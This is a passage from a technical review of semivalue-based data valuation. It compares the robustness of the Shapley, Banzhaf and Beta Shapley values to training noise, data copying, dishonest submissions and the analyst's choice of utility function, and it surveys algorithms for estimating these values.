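Wang and Jia tested whether stable rankings are also good ones, using neural networks on 13 classification datasets. They used 2,000 training points for three image datasets, 500 for Click and 200 for the other nine. They compared Data Banzhaf with leave-one-out, Data Shapley and four versions of Beta Shapley. Their Beta Shapley estimator became numerically unstable on larger datasets, so they ran it only on the nine smallest.

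One experiment rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and trained a network by sampling each example with probability equal to its rescaled value. The other flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the points as mislabeled. Flagging a random tenth would give an F1 score of about 0.10.

| Weighting | Weighted training: datasets where best | Flipped labels: datasets where best | Average F1, nine small datasets | Average F1, four larger datasets |
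|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 10, and 1 tie | 6 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Shapley | 1 tie | 3 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1 | 3 | 0.42 | |
| Beta(16,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Data Banzhaf leads in weighted training, but by small amounts. On average, a network trained with its weights is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained on equally weighted examples, and 0.8 points more accurate than one trained with Data Shapley weights. On the nine small datasets, it is only 0.4 points ahead of Beta(4,1). On the handwritten digits of MNIST, its lead of half a point over Data Shapley is much smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points.

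Wang and Jia's results only weakly support their description of Data Banzhaf as the best overall for flipped labels. It is best on 6 of 13 datasets, and its average F1 over all 13 is 0.33, against 0.35 for Data Shapley. On two datasets, Fraud and Wind, Data Shapley is ahead by about 0.2. Data Banzhaf does best on the larger datasets, where all the methods score poorly. That pattern could again come from the estimators, because each method had 100,000 samples, enough for about 500 joining orders of 200 points but only 50 orders of 2,000 points.

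### Choosing the weight to suit the noise

Li and Yu responded to the main objection by modelling the noise and deriving the fixed inclusion probability p that makes the weighted Banzhaf value most robust to it. The noise in 2^n utilities has far too many variances and correlations to estimate, so they assumed a simple structure called Kronecker noise. Each training point has a pair of random numbers, one for when the point is in the subset S and one for when it is absent. The error in U(S) is the product of the n numbers that apply to S.

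Three quantities then describe all the noise: the variance v_out of the number for an absent point, the variance v_in of the number for a present point, and the covariance v_both between the two. They are the same for every training point. Adding a point to a subset multiplies the variance of its error by v_in/v_out, so noise can grow or shrink with subset size. Li and Yu prove that, if v_both is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

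p = (v_out − v_both) / (v_out + v_in − 2v_both)

When the two variances are equal, p is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If the noise grows as points are added, p falls below 1/2 and the rule gives more weight to smaller, less noisy subsets. For example, with v_out = 0.5, v_in = 1.5 and no covariance, p is 0.25.

The formula is the standard one for combining two noisy measurements into the least noisy average. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each of the other n − 1 points multiplies the variance of the noise in i's value by V, the variance of (1 − p) times that point's "absent" number plus p times its "present" number. The formula gives the p that makes V smallest. In the example, V is 0.375 at p = 0.25 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, a ratio of 0.75. With ten points, this ratio is raised to the ninth power, so the standard deviation of the noise at p = 0.25 is about 27% of its level under the ordinary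 Banzhaf value.

Li and Yu define the most robust semivalue as the one that minimizes the worst-case entropy of the values, a measure of how widely the whole list scatters from run to run. This criterion measures only the noise, not how far apart the true values are, so a rule could score well by making all the values small. Wang and Jia rejected a similar measure as their main definition because semivalues differ in scale, and preferred one based on rankings.

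In tests on ten data points, with artificial noise that followed their model, Li and Yu nevertheless found that the predicted p gave the most stable ranking, and that the ordinary Banzhaf value was not always best. When they fitted the model to real training noise, they got a p of 0.53, close to the ordinary Banzhaf value's 0.5. Fitting the model requires training repeatedly on every subset, which is impossible for datasets of a useful size.

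Li and Yu also measured stability on the 20 larger datasets that they had used to retest Beta Shapley. They repeated the calculation with ten random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The models were mostly logistic regressions trained in a single pass over the data, a tiny batch at a time. The averages over the 20 datasets are:

| Weighting | Rank correlation between runs | F1 for flipped labels |
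|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, best p for each dataset | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Banzhaf | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Shapley | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value (p = 1/2) was the most stable choice on only one dataset. The most stable p was lower on 16 datasets and higher on three. This fits a model in which noise grows with subset size, but it could also mean that data points differ more clearly in small subsets. Choosing p after seeing the results makes the top row look better than it should. The ordinary Banzhaf value's lead over the Shapley value doesn't depend on such a choice, although the two values were computed with different estimators.

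A more stable ranking can be less useful, because a ranking can be highly repeatable when it depends on very little. On the Bioresponse dataset, the most stable rule used p = 0, which scores each point only by the model trained on that point alone. Its rankings from different seeds had a correlation of 0.997, but p = 0.05 was better at finding the wrong labels.

### Other ways to handle random training

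Researchers outside cooperative game theory have tried changing what a score measures instead of changing the weights. *f-INE* (2025) found that existing influence scores, which estimate the effect of removing one training example, were inconsistent across random seeds. It measures influence with a statistical test instead. Because training is random, how strongly it pushes the model towards the right answer on a test example varies from run to run. The test compares the distribution of this push with and without the training point. The easier it is to tell the two distributions apart, the more influential the point.

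In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs changes with the dataset. They find training examples that drastically change this distribution but not necessarily its mean. Such an example might make a network do very well in some runs and fail in others. A semivalue based on average accuracy would give it little or no credit, even though it matters to anyone who plans to train the model only once.

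The opposite approach is to fix the randomness. *MAGIC* (2025) attributes the behaviour of one particular model, so that its outputs vary only with the training data. Averaging these attributions over many seeds gives the effect on a typical model. A score for a single model is useful for explaining a system already in use. It is less suitable for paying contributors, because a hospital's share would depend partly on the buyer's random seed.

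## How copied data and the choice of utility function change the credit

Random seeds shift payments unintentionally, but once money depends on data values, people also have reasons to shift payments on purpose. An owner can submit the same record twice, and a buyer can pick the performance score that suits a favoured supplier, both without breaking any of the axioms.

### What a copy earns its owner

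A market has two records, a and c from the three-point example, with different owners. Record a scores 30 alone and adds 25 to c, so its Shapley value is 27.5. The owner of a then registers under a second name and submits b, an exact copy of a. The full set still scores 40, so the buyer gains nothing. The table gives the owner's total credit for submitting one record, two identical records and so on, each under a separate name.

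| Semivalue | 1 record | 2 records | 3 records | 10 records | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 29 | 46.67 | 58.57 | 91.21 | 120 |
| Shapley | 27.5 | 28.33 | 28.75 | 29.55 | 30 |
| Banzhaf | 27.5 | 27.5 | 20.63 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Beta(1,4) | 26 | 10.67 | 5.43 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow from the mixing measure, which sets the probability t that each other record is present. Let f(t) be what a single record adds on average at a given t. For record a, f(t) = 30 − 5t, because a adds 30 without c and 25 with it. If the owner submits two copies, each adds f(t) when the other is absent, which has probability 1 − t, and nothing when the other is present. Together they receive 2(1 − t) f(t), so copying multiplies the owner's total by 2(1 − t). This raises the total if t is below 1/2, lowers it if t is above 1/2, and leaves it unchanged at 1/2.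 With m identical records, the factor is m(1 − t)^(m−1).

The Banzhaf value always uses t = 1/2, so its factors for one, two, three and four copies are 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. Leave-one-out uses t = 1, where the factor is zero for any number of copies above one. The Shapley value draws t uniformly, and the factor for two copies, 2(1 − t), averages 1. The second copy therefore keeps the total weight the same but moves some of it from large t to small t, where a record usually adds more. In terms of arrival times, only the earliest copy earns credit, and with m copies it arrives at time 1/(m + 1) on average. The owner's total is therefore 30 − 5/(m + 1), which approaches 30, the utility of a alone, as m grows. Beta(4,1) puts four times as much density near t = 0 as the Shapley value does, so its total approaches 120, three times the utility of the full set.

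### Which weightings resist copying

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved the general version for games with diminishing returns, in which a player never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. They also assumed that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. Under these conditions, adding a copy never lowers the owner's Shapley total, and each further copy adds less to that total than the one before. The owner's Banzhaf total stays the same after the first copy, as 2-efficiency would suggest, and then falls towards zero as more copies are added.

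They also give an exact test for whether a weighting is safe from copying. Because copies add nothing to each other, the owner's total after copying is still a weighted sum of the original contributions D_s(i), with new weights. For example, with three owners, one copy changes the Shapley weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A weighting is safe from copying if and only if, for every size s and any number of copies, the new weights on sizes 0 to s add up to no more than the old ones. The Shapley weights fail at size 0, where 1/2 exceeds 1/3.

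For weightings that extend to datasets of every size, this test reduces to one rule: a weighting resists copying in every game with diminishing returns only if its mixing measure gives no probability to values of t below 1/2. The Banzhaf value, leave-one-out, and weighted Banzhaf values with p of at least 1/2 all pass. Every version of Beta Shapley fails, including Beta(1,4), even though it penalizes copying heavily in the table. In a large dataset, if a record helps only when fewer than about 30% of the other records are present, copying it raises its owner's Beta(1,4) total by about half.

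Weights that work well for finding bad labels can reward copying. Li and Yu found that a weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.05 was usually best for finding bad labels, but it pays an owner with 19 or 20 identical records about 7.5 times as much as an owner with one. Such weights are suitable for cleaning a dataset, where nobody profits from a high score, but not for setting payments.

The result depends on diminishing returns. If two records are useless apart and worth 10 together, each has a Shapley value of 5. If one owner adds a copy of their record, their total falls to 3.33, because the first copy in a random ordering is now more likely to come before the other owner's record, when it adds no value.

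Slightly altering copies to hide them makes little difference in theory. Han and colleagues suppose that an altered copy adds at most a small amount ε to any group that already contains another version of the record. The owner of m altered records then gains at most mε more than the owner of m exact copies. So the Banzhaf value still discourages near-copies, unless the owner submits so many that the small gains add up, and a buyer who uses the Shapley value can't solve the problem by deleting exact duplicates.

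They tested the theory on data markets with three to five honest sellers and one who copied. The buyer trained neural networks on the sellers' forest-cover records or small photographs. Average contributions shrank as groups grew, and copies added almost nothing to groups that already contained one, so both assumptions held approximately. As the number of copies increased, the copying seller's share of all payments rose under the Shapley value and fell under the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out results fluctuated with the randomness of training.

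Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value". It keeps the Shapley weights for middle-sized and large groups, and it cuts the weight on each smaller group to the weight of a single middle-sized group. In the example, this lowers the copying owner's total from 27.5 to 18.33. However, the weights no longer add up to 1, so the rule isn't a semivalue. With three records, the total weights for groups of zero, one and two other records are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so a record that always adds 12 gets a credit of 10.

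### Fixed budgets and other people's copies

Under the Banzhaf value, a first copy leaves the owner's payment unchanged only if the buyer pays a fixed price per unit of value. Suppose the buyer instead divides $600 in proportion to the values. Before the copy, a's owner has 27.5 of 40 Banzhaf points and receives $412.50. The copy leaves the owner's points unchanged but lowers c's value from 12.5 to 11.25, so the owner has 27.5 of 38.75 points and receives $425.81. Under the Shapley value, the same copy raises the payment from $412.50 to $425. Dividing a fixed sum therefore removes the Banzhaf value's advantage for the first copy, though a third identical record would still reduce the owner's payment.

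None of these rules stops someone from copying another person's data. If c's owner obtains a copy of a and submits it as b, the Banzhaf total for c's owner rises from 12.5 to 25, and the total for a's owner falls from 27.5 to 13.75. Under the Shapley value, c's owner gets 25.83.

Copying can do more damage under leave-one-out. The stolen copy earns nothing, but it reduces a's score to zero, so c's owner receives the whole $600 instead of $171. A rule that penalizes copying severely also penalizes innocent duplication, because the utilities are the same whoever had the record first.

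A buyer who knows who owns each record can avoid self-copying by treating each owner as one player. The owner of a and b then has a Shapley value of 27.5, the same as without the copy. The buyer has to check identities, since one person can register under several names.

### Several defensible utilities

The buyer chooses the utility function, and the learning task only partly determines it. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson point out that the task strictly determines only the model trained on all the data. Semivalues also need a score for the model trained on each smaller subset, and nobody would ever use most of these models. They examine choices of utility function that leave the final model unchanged but alter the credit.

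The analyst must choose how the utility function scores very small subsets. For example, a linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. The analyst could add a penalty that makes the problem solvable or treat such subsets as if they contained no data, and both are reasonable. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package for data valuation, ignores subsets with fewer than five points by default, whatever the dataset.

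In the three-point example, suppose the analyst decides one record is too few to train on and gives any set of one record a utility of zero. Record a then adds nothing to the empty set, 30 to {b} and 40 to {c}, so its Shapley value falls from 14.17 to 11.67. Record c adds 40 to either copy alone and 10 to the two copies together, so its value rises from 11.67 to 16.67. Record c now ranks first, and the total is still 40.

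The scale of the score can also affect the credit. A buyer who only wants the best model can use any scale that ranks models in the same order, so mean squared error and its square root work equally well. But if an early record cuts the squared error from 100 to 81 and a later one cuts it from 4 to 1, the improvements are 19 and 3, while after taking square roots both are 1. In the three-point game, squaring every utility and dividing by 40 keeps the empty set at 0 and the full set at 40, and preserves the ranking of the subsets. Yet a's Shapley value becomes 13.23 and c's becomes 13.54, so their order reverses again.

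The analyst must also decide how harmful different errors are. The net benefit of a medical classifier is its share of true positives minus p/(1 − p) times its share of false positives, where p is higher when false alarms are more harmful. At p = 0.5 a false alarm cancels one correct detection, and at p = 0.6 it cancels one and a half. If a patient's record adds 4 points to the true positives and 3 to the false positives, the record's value is 1 at p = 0.5 and −0.5 at p = 0.6. Few hospitals can judge these harms precisely enough to choose between the two values of p.

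Diehl and Wilson measured the effects on three classification and two regression datasets. They gave subsets below a cut-off size the score of an untrained model, and tried every cut-off up to a tenth of the dataset. For regression they switched between squared error and its square root, and for classification they tried 100 values of p from 0.5 to 0.6. They then compared each point's best and worst outcomes.

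On a dataset about credit, changing the cut-off for small subsets could shift the median point's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout, and some points' payouts by up to fifteen times. These figures are the gap between the most and least favourable cut-offs, so two analysts who chose independently would usually disagree by less. The average payout is also small when the trained model is only slightly better than an untrained one, which makes these ratios look large. But payouts to random groups containing 10% of the points also changed, so gains and losses within a group don't fully cancel.

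The analyst's choices also changed the rankings. A few points kept their rank under every choice, but the median point could move substantially. If the analyst discards the lowest-ranked 10%, between 2% and 5% of all points are kept under some choices and discarded under others, which is large relative to that 10%.

The Banzhaf value was much steadier than the Shapley value under changes to small subsets, because it gives them little weight. When Diehl and Wilson changed the scale of the score or the penalty for errors, the Banzhaf value was about as unstable as the Shapley value. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets, and its ranking doesn't change when the score changes scale, because it compares every reduced dataset with the same full one. Diehl and Wilson say that leave-one-out lacks replication robustness, but by Han's definition it is the most resistant of the three, since an owner who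 copies their data loses all credit for it.

### How a biased valuator can search

Whoever runs the valuation can exploit the choice of utility function. The simplest method is to compute the values under several reasonable utilities and report the set of values that most favours a chosen group of owners. The report looks normal because each of these utilities is defensible.

Searching for the small-subset cut-off takes little extra computation when the trained models can be reused. The valuator only needs the average utilities at each subset size, with and without each point. To test another cut-off, the valuator replaces some of those averages with the untrained model's score and adds up again.

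The valuator can also choose a separate rule for each subset size. A group's total credit is a sum over subsets, and the rule for one size affects only the utilities of subsets of that size, so the valuator can pick the best option for each size separately. With three options at each of 20 sizes, this takes 60 comparisons instead of a search through about 3.5 billion combinations. Each subset's utility raises the group's total through members inside the subset and lowers it through members outside, so the best options for the group tend to give high scores to subsets with many of its members.

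The search is even shorter for error costs. By linearity, a group's total at any p is its total for true positives minus p/(1 − p) times its total for false positives. This total moves in only one direction as p rises, so a biased valuator can find the most favourable setting by checking the two ends of the allowed range.

An honest analyst can run the same searches to find each owner's highest and lowest possible payouts, and so see how much the result depends on arbitrary choices.

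### Measuring how far a ranking moves

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared common scores in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*. They drew 100 training and 50 test points from each of eight datasets and trained logistic regressions. Every score used the same sampled subsets, so a change in ranking came from the score and not from sampling. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which equal the share of pairs of points in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Log-loss penalises confident wrong predictions.

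| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
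| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the Credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reverses almost three quarters of the pairs in the Shapley ranking. The same switch changes the Banzhaf ranking less than the Shapley ranking on seven datasets and more on Pol. Switching from accuracy to log-loss instead changes the Shapley ranking less on five of the eight datasets. With 50 test cases, each case changes accuracy by two percentage points, so the rankings might disagree less with larger test sets.

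Comparing every possible pair of scores this way is tedious, so Tamine and colleagues built a single measure from a geometric picture. They give each training point two coordinates. The first is its value when the utility is the share of test cases that the model correctly labels positive, and the second is its value when the utility is the share that the model labels positive, correctly or not. To a first approximation, accuracy, F1 and several other scores are weighted sums of these two shares, plus a constant. Each score then corresponds to a direction in the plane, and ranking the points by their values under that score means ordering them along that direction.

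Changing the score rotates the direction, and two points swap places in the ranking when the direction becomes perpendicular to the line between them. The robustness measure R_p is the average angle the direction must rotate, from a random start, before p pairs swap, divided by the largest possible average, 45 degrees. It therefore lies between 0 and 1. If all the points lie on one line, all pairs swap at once, and R_p is 1.

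One hundred points form 4,950 pairs. For p = 500, the Shapley value scored 0.06 on Titanic and 0.08 on Credit, while the Banzhaf value scored 0.44 and 0.82. The Banzhaf value scored highest in nearly every comparison, but it was behind on Breast for larger p. Tamine and colleagues explain this by comparing the contributions under the two basic scores at each subset size. On Titanic, the contributions agree most closely at middle sizes, where the Banzhaf value puts its weight. On Breast, they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue matters less.

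The measure needs no extra training because both coordinates come from the predictions of models the analyst has already trained. The remaining calculation takes time proportional to n² log n. But the measure averages over all directions, including some that no sensible buyer would use, such as a score that rewards missed cases, so it can miss disagreement between two particular scores. On Pol, the Banzhaf value has a higher R_p than the Shapley value, but its results under accuracy and F1 agree less well. R_p in this form doesn't cover log-loss, which isn't a function of the two basic shares.

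### Payments that reward honest data

Owners can also falsify what they submit, for example by adding noise so that competitors don't benefit from their data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, showed that a suitable utility makes honest submission the best strategy. In their setting, a few sources, such as hospitals, together train a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability distribution over its parameters and updates it with data. A trusted mediator scores each group of sources by how much their data raise the log-probability that the model gives to a validation set that no source has seen.

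A logarithmic score rewards honest submissions. Suppose a clinic's records justify a 70% chance that a patient in the hidden set is ill. If the model predicts 70%, the expected logarithm of the probability it gives to the true outcome is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. If the clinic submits each record three times, the model treats the copies as independent evidence and might predict 90%, which lowers the expected score to 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.76. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, because under both predictions the patient is probably ill.

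The same argument applies to semivalues. A source's semivalue is a weighted sum of the utilities of groups that include it, minus a weighted sum of the utilities of groups that don't. The source's submission can't affect the second sum. If everyone else is honest, an honest submission maximises the expected utility of every group in the first sum. Since the weights are non-negative, it also maximises the source's expected semivalue. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no source expects to gain by deviating alone. For the Shapley value, Sim and colleagues add that no other equilibrium gives the sources a higher expected total, because the values add up to the utility of the pooled data, and honest submissions maximise that utility in expectation.

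The proof assumes that all sources accept the same model, and that the model correctly describes how the validation data arise. It also assumes that each source submits only one dataset, which rules out registering copies under several names. If the semivalue puts all its weight on the empty set, a source should be honest whatever the others do, but its payment doesn't depend on whether its data duplicate someone else's. Putting more weight on small groups reduces the influence of dishonest sources but makes registering copies under several names more profitable.

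Sim and colleagues tested five kinds of dishonesty with three sources: withholding half the data, mislabelling or adding noise to the outputs, adding noise to the inputs, submitting everything three times and inventing mislabelled examples. They used synthetic data, heart disease records, power plant measurements and pictures of blood cells. On every dataset, the source received its highest Shapley value when it was honest. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation outputs, dishonest submissions sometimes scored higher, because those submissions made the model less certain and a less certain model is penalised less on noisy outputs.

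Limited budgets weaken the incentive to be honest. If the mediator divides every value by a factor that depends on the submissions, such as the largest value, the proof no longer works. The mediator must therefore fix the factor in advance. Even with a fixed factor, some values could exceed the budget. Capping payments solves that, but a source that reaches the cap has no strict incentive to be honest. In one test with a cap, a source that submitted all its data three times earned the same as it would have by submitting honestly.

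When no validation set exists, the mediator can hold back part of each source's data for scoring. It must score each source only on data held back from the other sources, because a source could otherwise make the rest of its data predict its own held-back part unusually well. As a result, two sources with equally useful data may receive slightly different payments, because they are scored on different data.

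### One owner among many

Payments also depend on how many owners take part. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one owner's dataset fixed and add other owners, whose datasets come independently from a common population. They assume that the utility is a smooth function of the mixture of data in the pool. With I owners in total, the fixed owner's Shapley value is approximately

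(size of the owner's dataset / average size) × g × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I−1)) / I

Here g is the rate at which utility changes when the pool's mixture moves slightly towards the owner's data. An owner who joins k others moves the mixture by about 1/k if the datasets are equally large, and the Shapley value averages these effects over all k. The sum in the formula grows like log I, so the value shrinks like (log I)/I. The approximation error shrinks faster, like 1/I.

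If g stays the same, the Shapley value falls to 18% of its former size when the number of owners goes from 10 to 100, and to 14% when it goes from 100 to 1,000. An equal share of a fixed total would fall to 10% each time. The Shapley value falls more slowly because small groups contribute much of it. With 1,000 owners, groups of at most 31 others account for about 3% of the possible group sizes but over half of the sum. The Banzhaf value gives such groups almost no weight, and the same reasoning suggests that it shrinks like 1/I.

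The average of g, weighted by dataset size, is zero because moving the pool towards every owner in proportion to size leaves it unchanged. In a large enough market, owners therefore have positive Shapley values if their data differ from the pool in a helpful direction, and negative values if the direction is harmful. Owners with typical data get very little. A market that can't charge its suppliers would have to raise the negative values to zero, and the payments would then exceed the total utility.

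An owner with a positive g can also cheat the formula by submitting every record twice within one dataset. This doubles the dataset's size without changing its mixture, so the payment roughly doubles when there are many owners. The trick works because the formula assumes that only the mixture matters. Real models also benefit from more distinct data, and complex training procedures may not be smooth in the required sense, so the formula is better as a guide to large markets than as a pricing rule.

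Small values are also harder to estimate. With 1,000 owners, the last two factors of the formula come to 0.0075 times g, so an error of 0.01, which would be harmless with ten owners, could exceed the value. Tamine and colleagues conclude that estimation errors must shrink faster than (log I)/I for the estimates to remain accurate relative to the values.

### Settling the utility in advance

The best way to stop people from picking a utility function that suits them is to choose it before anyone knows whom it favours. A buyer and the data owners can agree on the learning algorithm, the treatment of small subsets, the scale of the score, the costs of errors and the factor that converts values into money. Using an estimate of the model's revenue as the utility would give them a concrete figure to debate. They should also agree on who counts as one owner, since an owner who registers under several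 names can get around the other rules.

The mediator has to keep the validation cases secret while publishing the rule for scoring them, because an owner who knows the exact cases can discard records that don't help with them. Depositing the cases with a third party before the owners submit anything would stop the buyer from replacing them later.

A utility that data owners agree on can still favor some of them. Owners know their own data and will argue for the scores that suit them, and a large supplier may have more influence than a single patient. Diehl and Wilson suggest documenting how the analysts built the utility, deciding by consensus, or setting industry rules that limit the acceptable choices. They warn that transparency alone may not be enough if the valuator can still choose any utility.

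For this reason the buyer should also publish how the results change under the alternatives that the parties rejected. Changing the score, the error costs or the cut-off for small subsets reuses models that the buyer has already trained, so these checks need almost no extra computation. Changing the type of model requires new training, but the buyer should check at least one other type, because the health centres in Ghorbani and Zou's study changed rank considerably between a logistic regression and a random forest. The buyer can report each owner's lowest and highest payment next to the agreed one. If two owners swap places within those ranges, as a and c do in the three-point example, paying them the same amount is easier to defend than paying either one more.

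## Estimating the values without training on every subset

Computing a semivalue exactly requires the utility of all 2^n subsets of the n training points, and each utility requires training and testing a model. The three-point example requires at most eight models. With 30 points and one second per model, the training would take 34 years. Leave-one-out is an exception, since it requires only n + 1 models.

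*DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to reduce computation: train on fewer subsets, or make each utility faster to obtain. Sampling subsets works for a few thousand points and small models. For large neural networks, even training on a sample of subsets takes too much computation, so researchers have replaced the retrained models with substitutes that require less. This changes the game that the values describe.

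### Sampling joining orders

Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm for the Shapley value follows its definition as an average over joining orders. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Put the training points in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each point with the change in utility.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each point's credits.

Each order requires training about n models and gives one contribution per point. The contributions in each order add up to U(N), so the estimates have the right total no matter how few orders the analyst samples.

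Truncation avoids training many of these models. Points that arrive late usually add little, so once the utility of the current subset is close enough to U(N), the algorithm stops training and gives the remaining points in that order zero credit. In the three-point example, utility reaches 40 after two points in the order a, c, b, so b correctly gets zero without a third model. But if "close enough" means within 10, the order a, b, c stops after a, at 30. Point c then gets zero instead of 10, and the credits in that order total 30 instead of 40. Truncation drops contributions to large subsets, so in effect it moves the Shapley value towards rules that favour small ones. It avoids little training when most subsets score far below the full set.

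### Weighted sampling for Beta Shapley

Kwon and Zou sample subsets as for the Shapley value, then reweight the contributions. As Li and Yu describe it, the method draws a size s uniformly from 0 to n − 1 and then a random subset of that size without point i. It trains one model with i and one without, and multiplies the difference in utility by n × q_s. For three points and Beta(4,1), the multipliers for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0.8 and 0.2. Point a's contributions at those sizes are 30, 12.5 and 0. Multiplying each by its weight and averaging the results gives 23.33, the exact Beta(4,1) value for a. An analyst who stores the contributions by size can reuse them for any other α and β.

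Large multipliers make the estimates unreliable. With 200 points and Beta(16,1), a contribution to the empty set is multiplied by almost 15, while most of the sampled subsets barely count. For the Banzhaf value, the largest multiplier grows with the square root of n, and the theoretical bound on the number of models grows with the square of that multiplier. The problem is much worse when subsets are sampled with the Banzhaf probabilities and the results are converted to Shapley values. With only 24 points, the multiplier for the empty set exceeds 300,000, so a single draw can dominate the estimate. Li and Yu saw sudden jumps in the error of such estimators when they trained a small network on 24 pictures of clothing.

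Wang and Jia left Beta Shapley out of their 2022 tests on datasets of 1,000 points or more because it was numerically unstable. The likely reason is that the weight on a subset involves the number of subsets of its size. For subsets containing half the data, that number exceeds the largest value a standard 64-bit floating-point number can hold, about 10^308, once the dataset has roughly 1,030 points.

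The numerical part of the problem is avoidable. The total weights q_s are all at most 1, and each can be computed from the one before without the huge subset counts. For Beta(16,1) and 2,000 points, the smallest weight is around 10^−40, well within double-precision range. Li and Yu ran Beta(16,1) on 1,000 points in their 2023 comparison. Large multipliers are a separate, statistical problem, and removing them requires a different estimator.

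### Using every model for every point

The methods above compute each contribution from two utilities and use it to estimate one point's value. Wang and Jia's estimator for the Banzhaf value uses each trained model to estimate the values of all n points. In each round, it forms a subset by including each point with probability 1/2, trains a model on that subset and records the utility. After many rounds, it estimates a point's value as the average utility of the sampled subsets that contain the point minus the average utility of those that don't.

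Suppose six rounds on the three-point example produce these subsets:

| Sampled subset | Utility |
|---|---|
| a and c | 40 |
| b | 30 |
| no data | 0 |
| a, b and c | 40 |
| c | 15 |
| a and b | 30 |

The three subsets containing a have an average utility of 36.67, and the three without it average 15, so a's estimate is 21.67. The same six utilities give b 33.33 − 18.33 = 15 and c 31.67 − 20 = 11.67. The exact Banzhaf values are 13.75, 13.75 and 11.25. The estimates for b and c are close, but a's is far too high, even though a and b are copies. The sampled subsets containing a happened to be larger than those without it, so a received some of the credit for b and c. Using all eight subsets once each would make the estimates exact.

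Sampling marginal contributions separately takes two trained models per contribution, and each contribution is used for only one point. The reuse estimator for Banzhaf values instead uses every model to estimate every point's value, and Wang and Jia's bounds show that its advantage grows with the number of points, n. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst wants every estimate to be within ε of the exact value with high probability, which is accuracy in the maximum norm. Separate sampling then takes on the order of n/ε² models and the reuse estimator on the order of 1/ε², ignoring a factor that grows like log n. If ε instead limits the Euclidean distance between the estimated and exact lists of values, the number of models falls from n²/ε² to n/ε². Wang and Jia also prove that any Banzhaf estimator needs at least about 1/ε models in the maximum norm, so an improvement by a factor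 of 1/ε may still be possible.

Experimental results are consistent with this. On ten artificial points whose exact values are known, the reuse estimator's error fell much faster than that of separate sampling. On handwritten digits, its ranking stabilized sooner than those from two Shapley estimators, though a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct.

### Why the simple formula fits so few rules

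The reuse estimator subtracts one plain average from another. This gives a semivalue only if adding any point to any subset multiplies the chance of drawing that subset by the same number. Let p be the chance that a sampled subset contains point i, and let r give the chance of drawing each subset. For a subset S without i, S with i has weight r(S with i)/p in the first average, and S has weight r(S)/(1 − p) in the second. A semivalue is a weighted average of differences U(S with i) − U(S), so the two weights must be equal, and r(S with i) must be p/(1 − p) times r(S).

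Sampling does this only if it includes every point independently with probability p, which produces the weighted Banzhaf value. The weight on a single subset must then change by a constant factor with each added point. The Shapley value doesn't meet this condition even with three points, because its weights on a single subset of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3.

Every weighted Banzhaf value has this formula, although Wang and Jia describe it as unique to the Banzhaf value. They are right that it does not apply to the Shapley value or Beta Shapley. An analyst can still reuse every model for those rules, but only by multiplying each utility by a factor that depends on the subset's size, and a poor choice of sampling scheme makes these factors very large.

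### Near-linear cost for the whole family

Li and Yu's one-sample-fits-all method estimates each D_s(i) as the difference between two plain averages, the average utility of subsets with point i and of subsets without it. It keeps both averages separately for every point and subset size. It computes them exactly for the smallest and largest subsets, which takes 2n + 2 models. It then repeatedly draws a size and a random subset of that size, trains one model, and updates one average for every point. It applies the weights only at the end, and they are never above 1.

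The remaining choice is how often to draw each subset size. A subset of two points updates the "contains i" average for only two points, so very small and very large subsets need extra draws. Li and Yu draw size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)). With 1,000 points, this makes size 2 about 11 times as likely as size 500. The number of models needed then grows like n log n for all Beta Shapley values with α and β of at least 1. The best earlier guarantee was n(log n)² for the Shapley value and n(log n)³ for Beta Shapley with one parameter above 1. For weighted Banzhaf values, the growth is n^1.5 log n, or n log n if the analyst tunes the size distribution to the particular rule.

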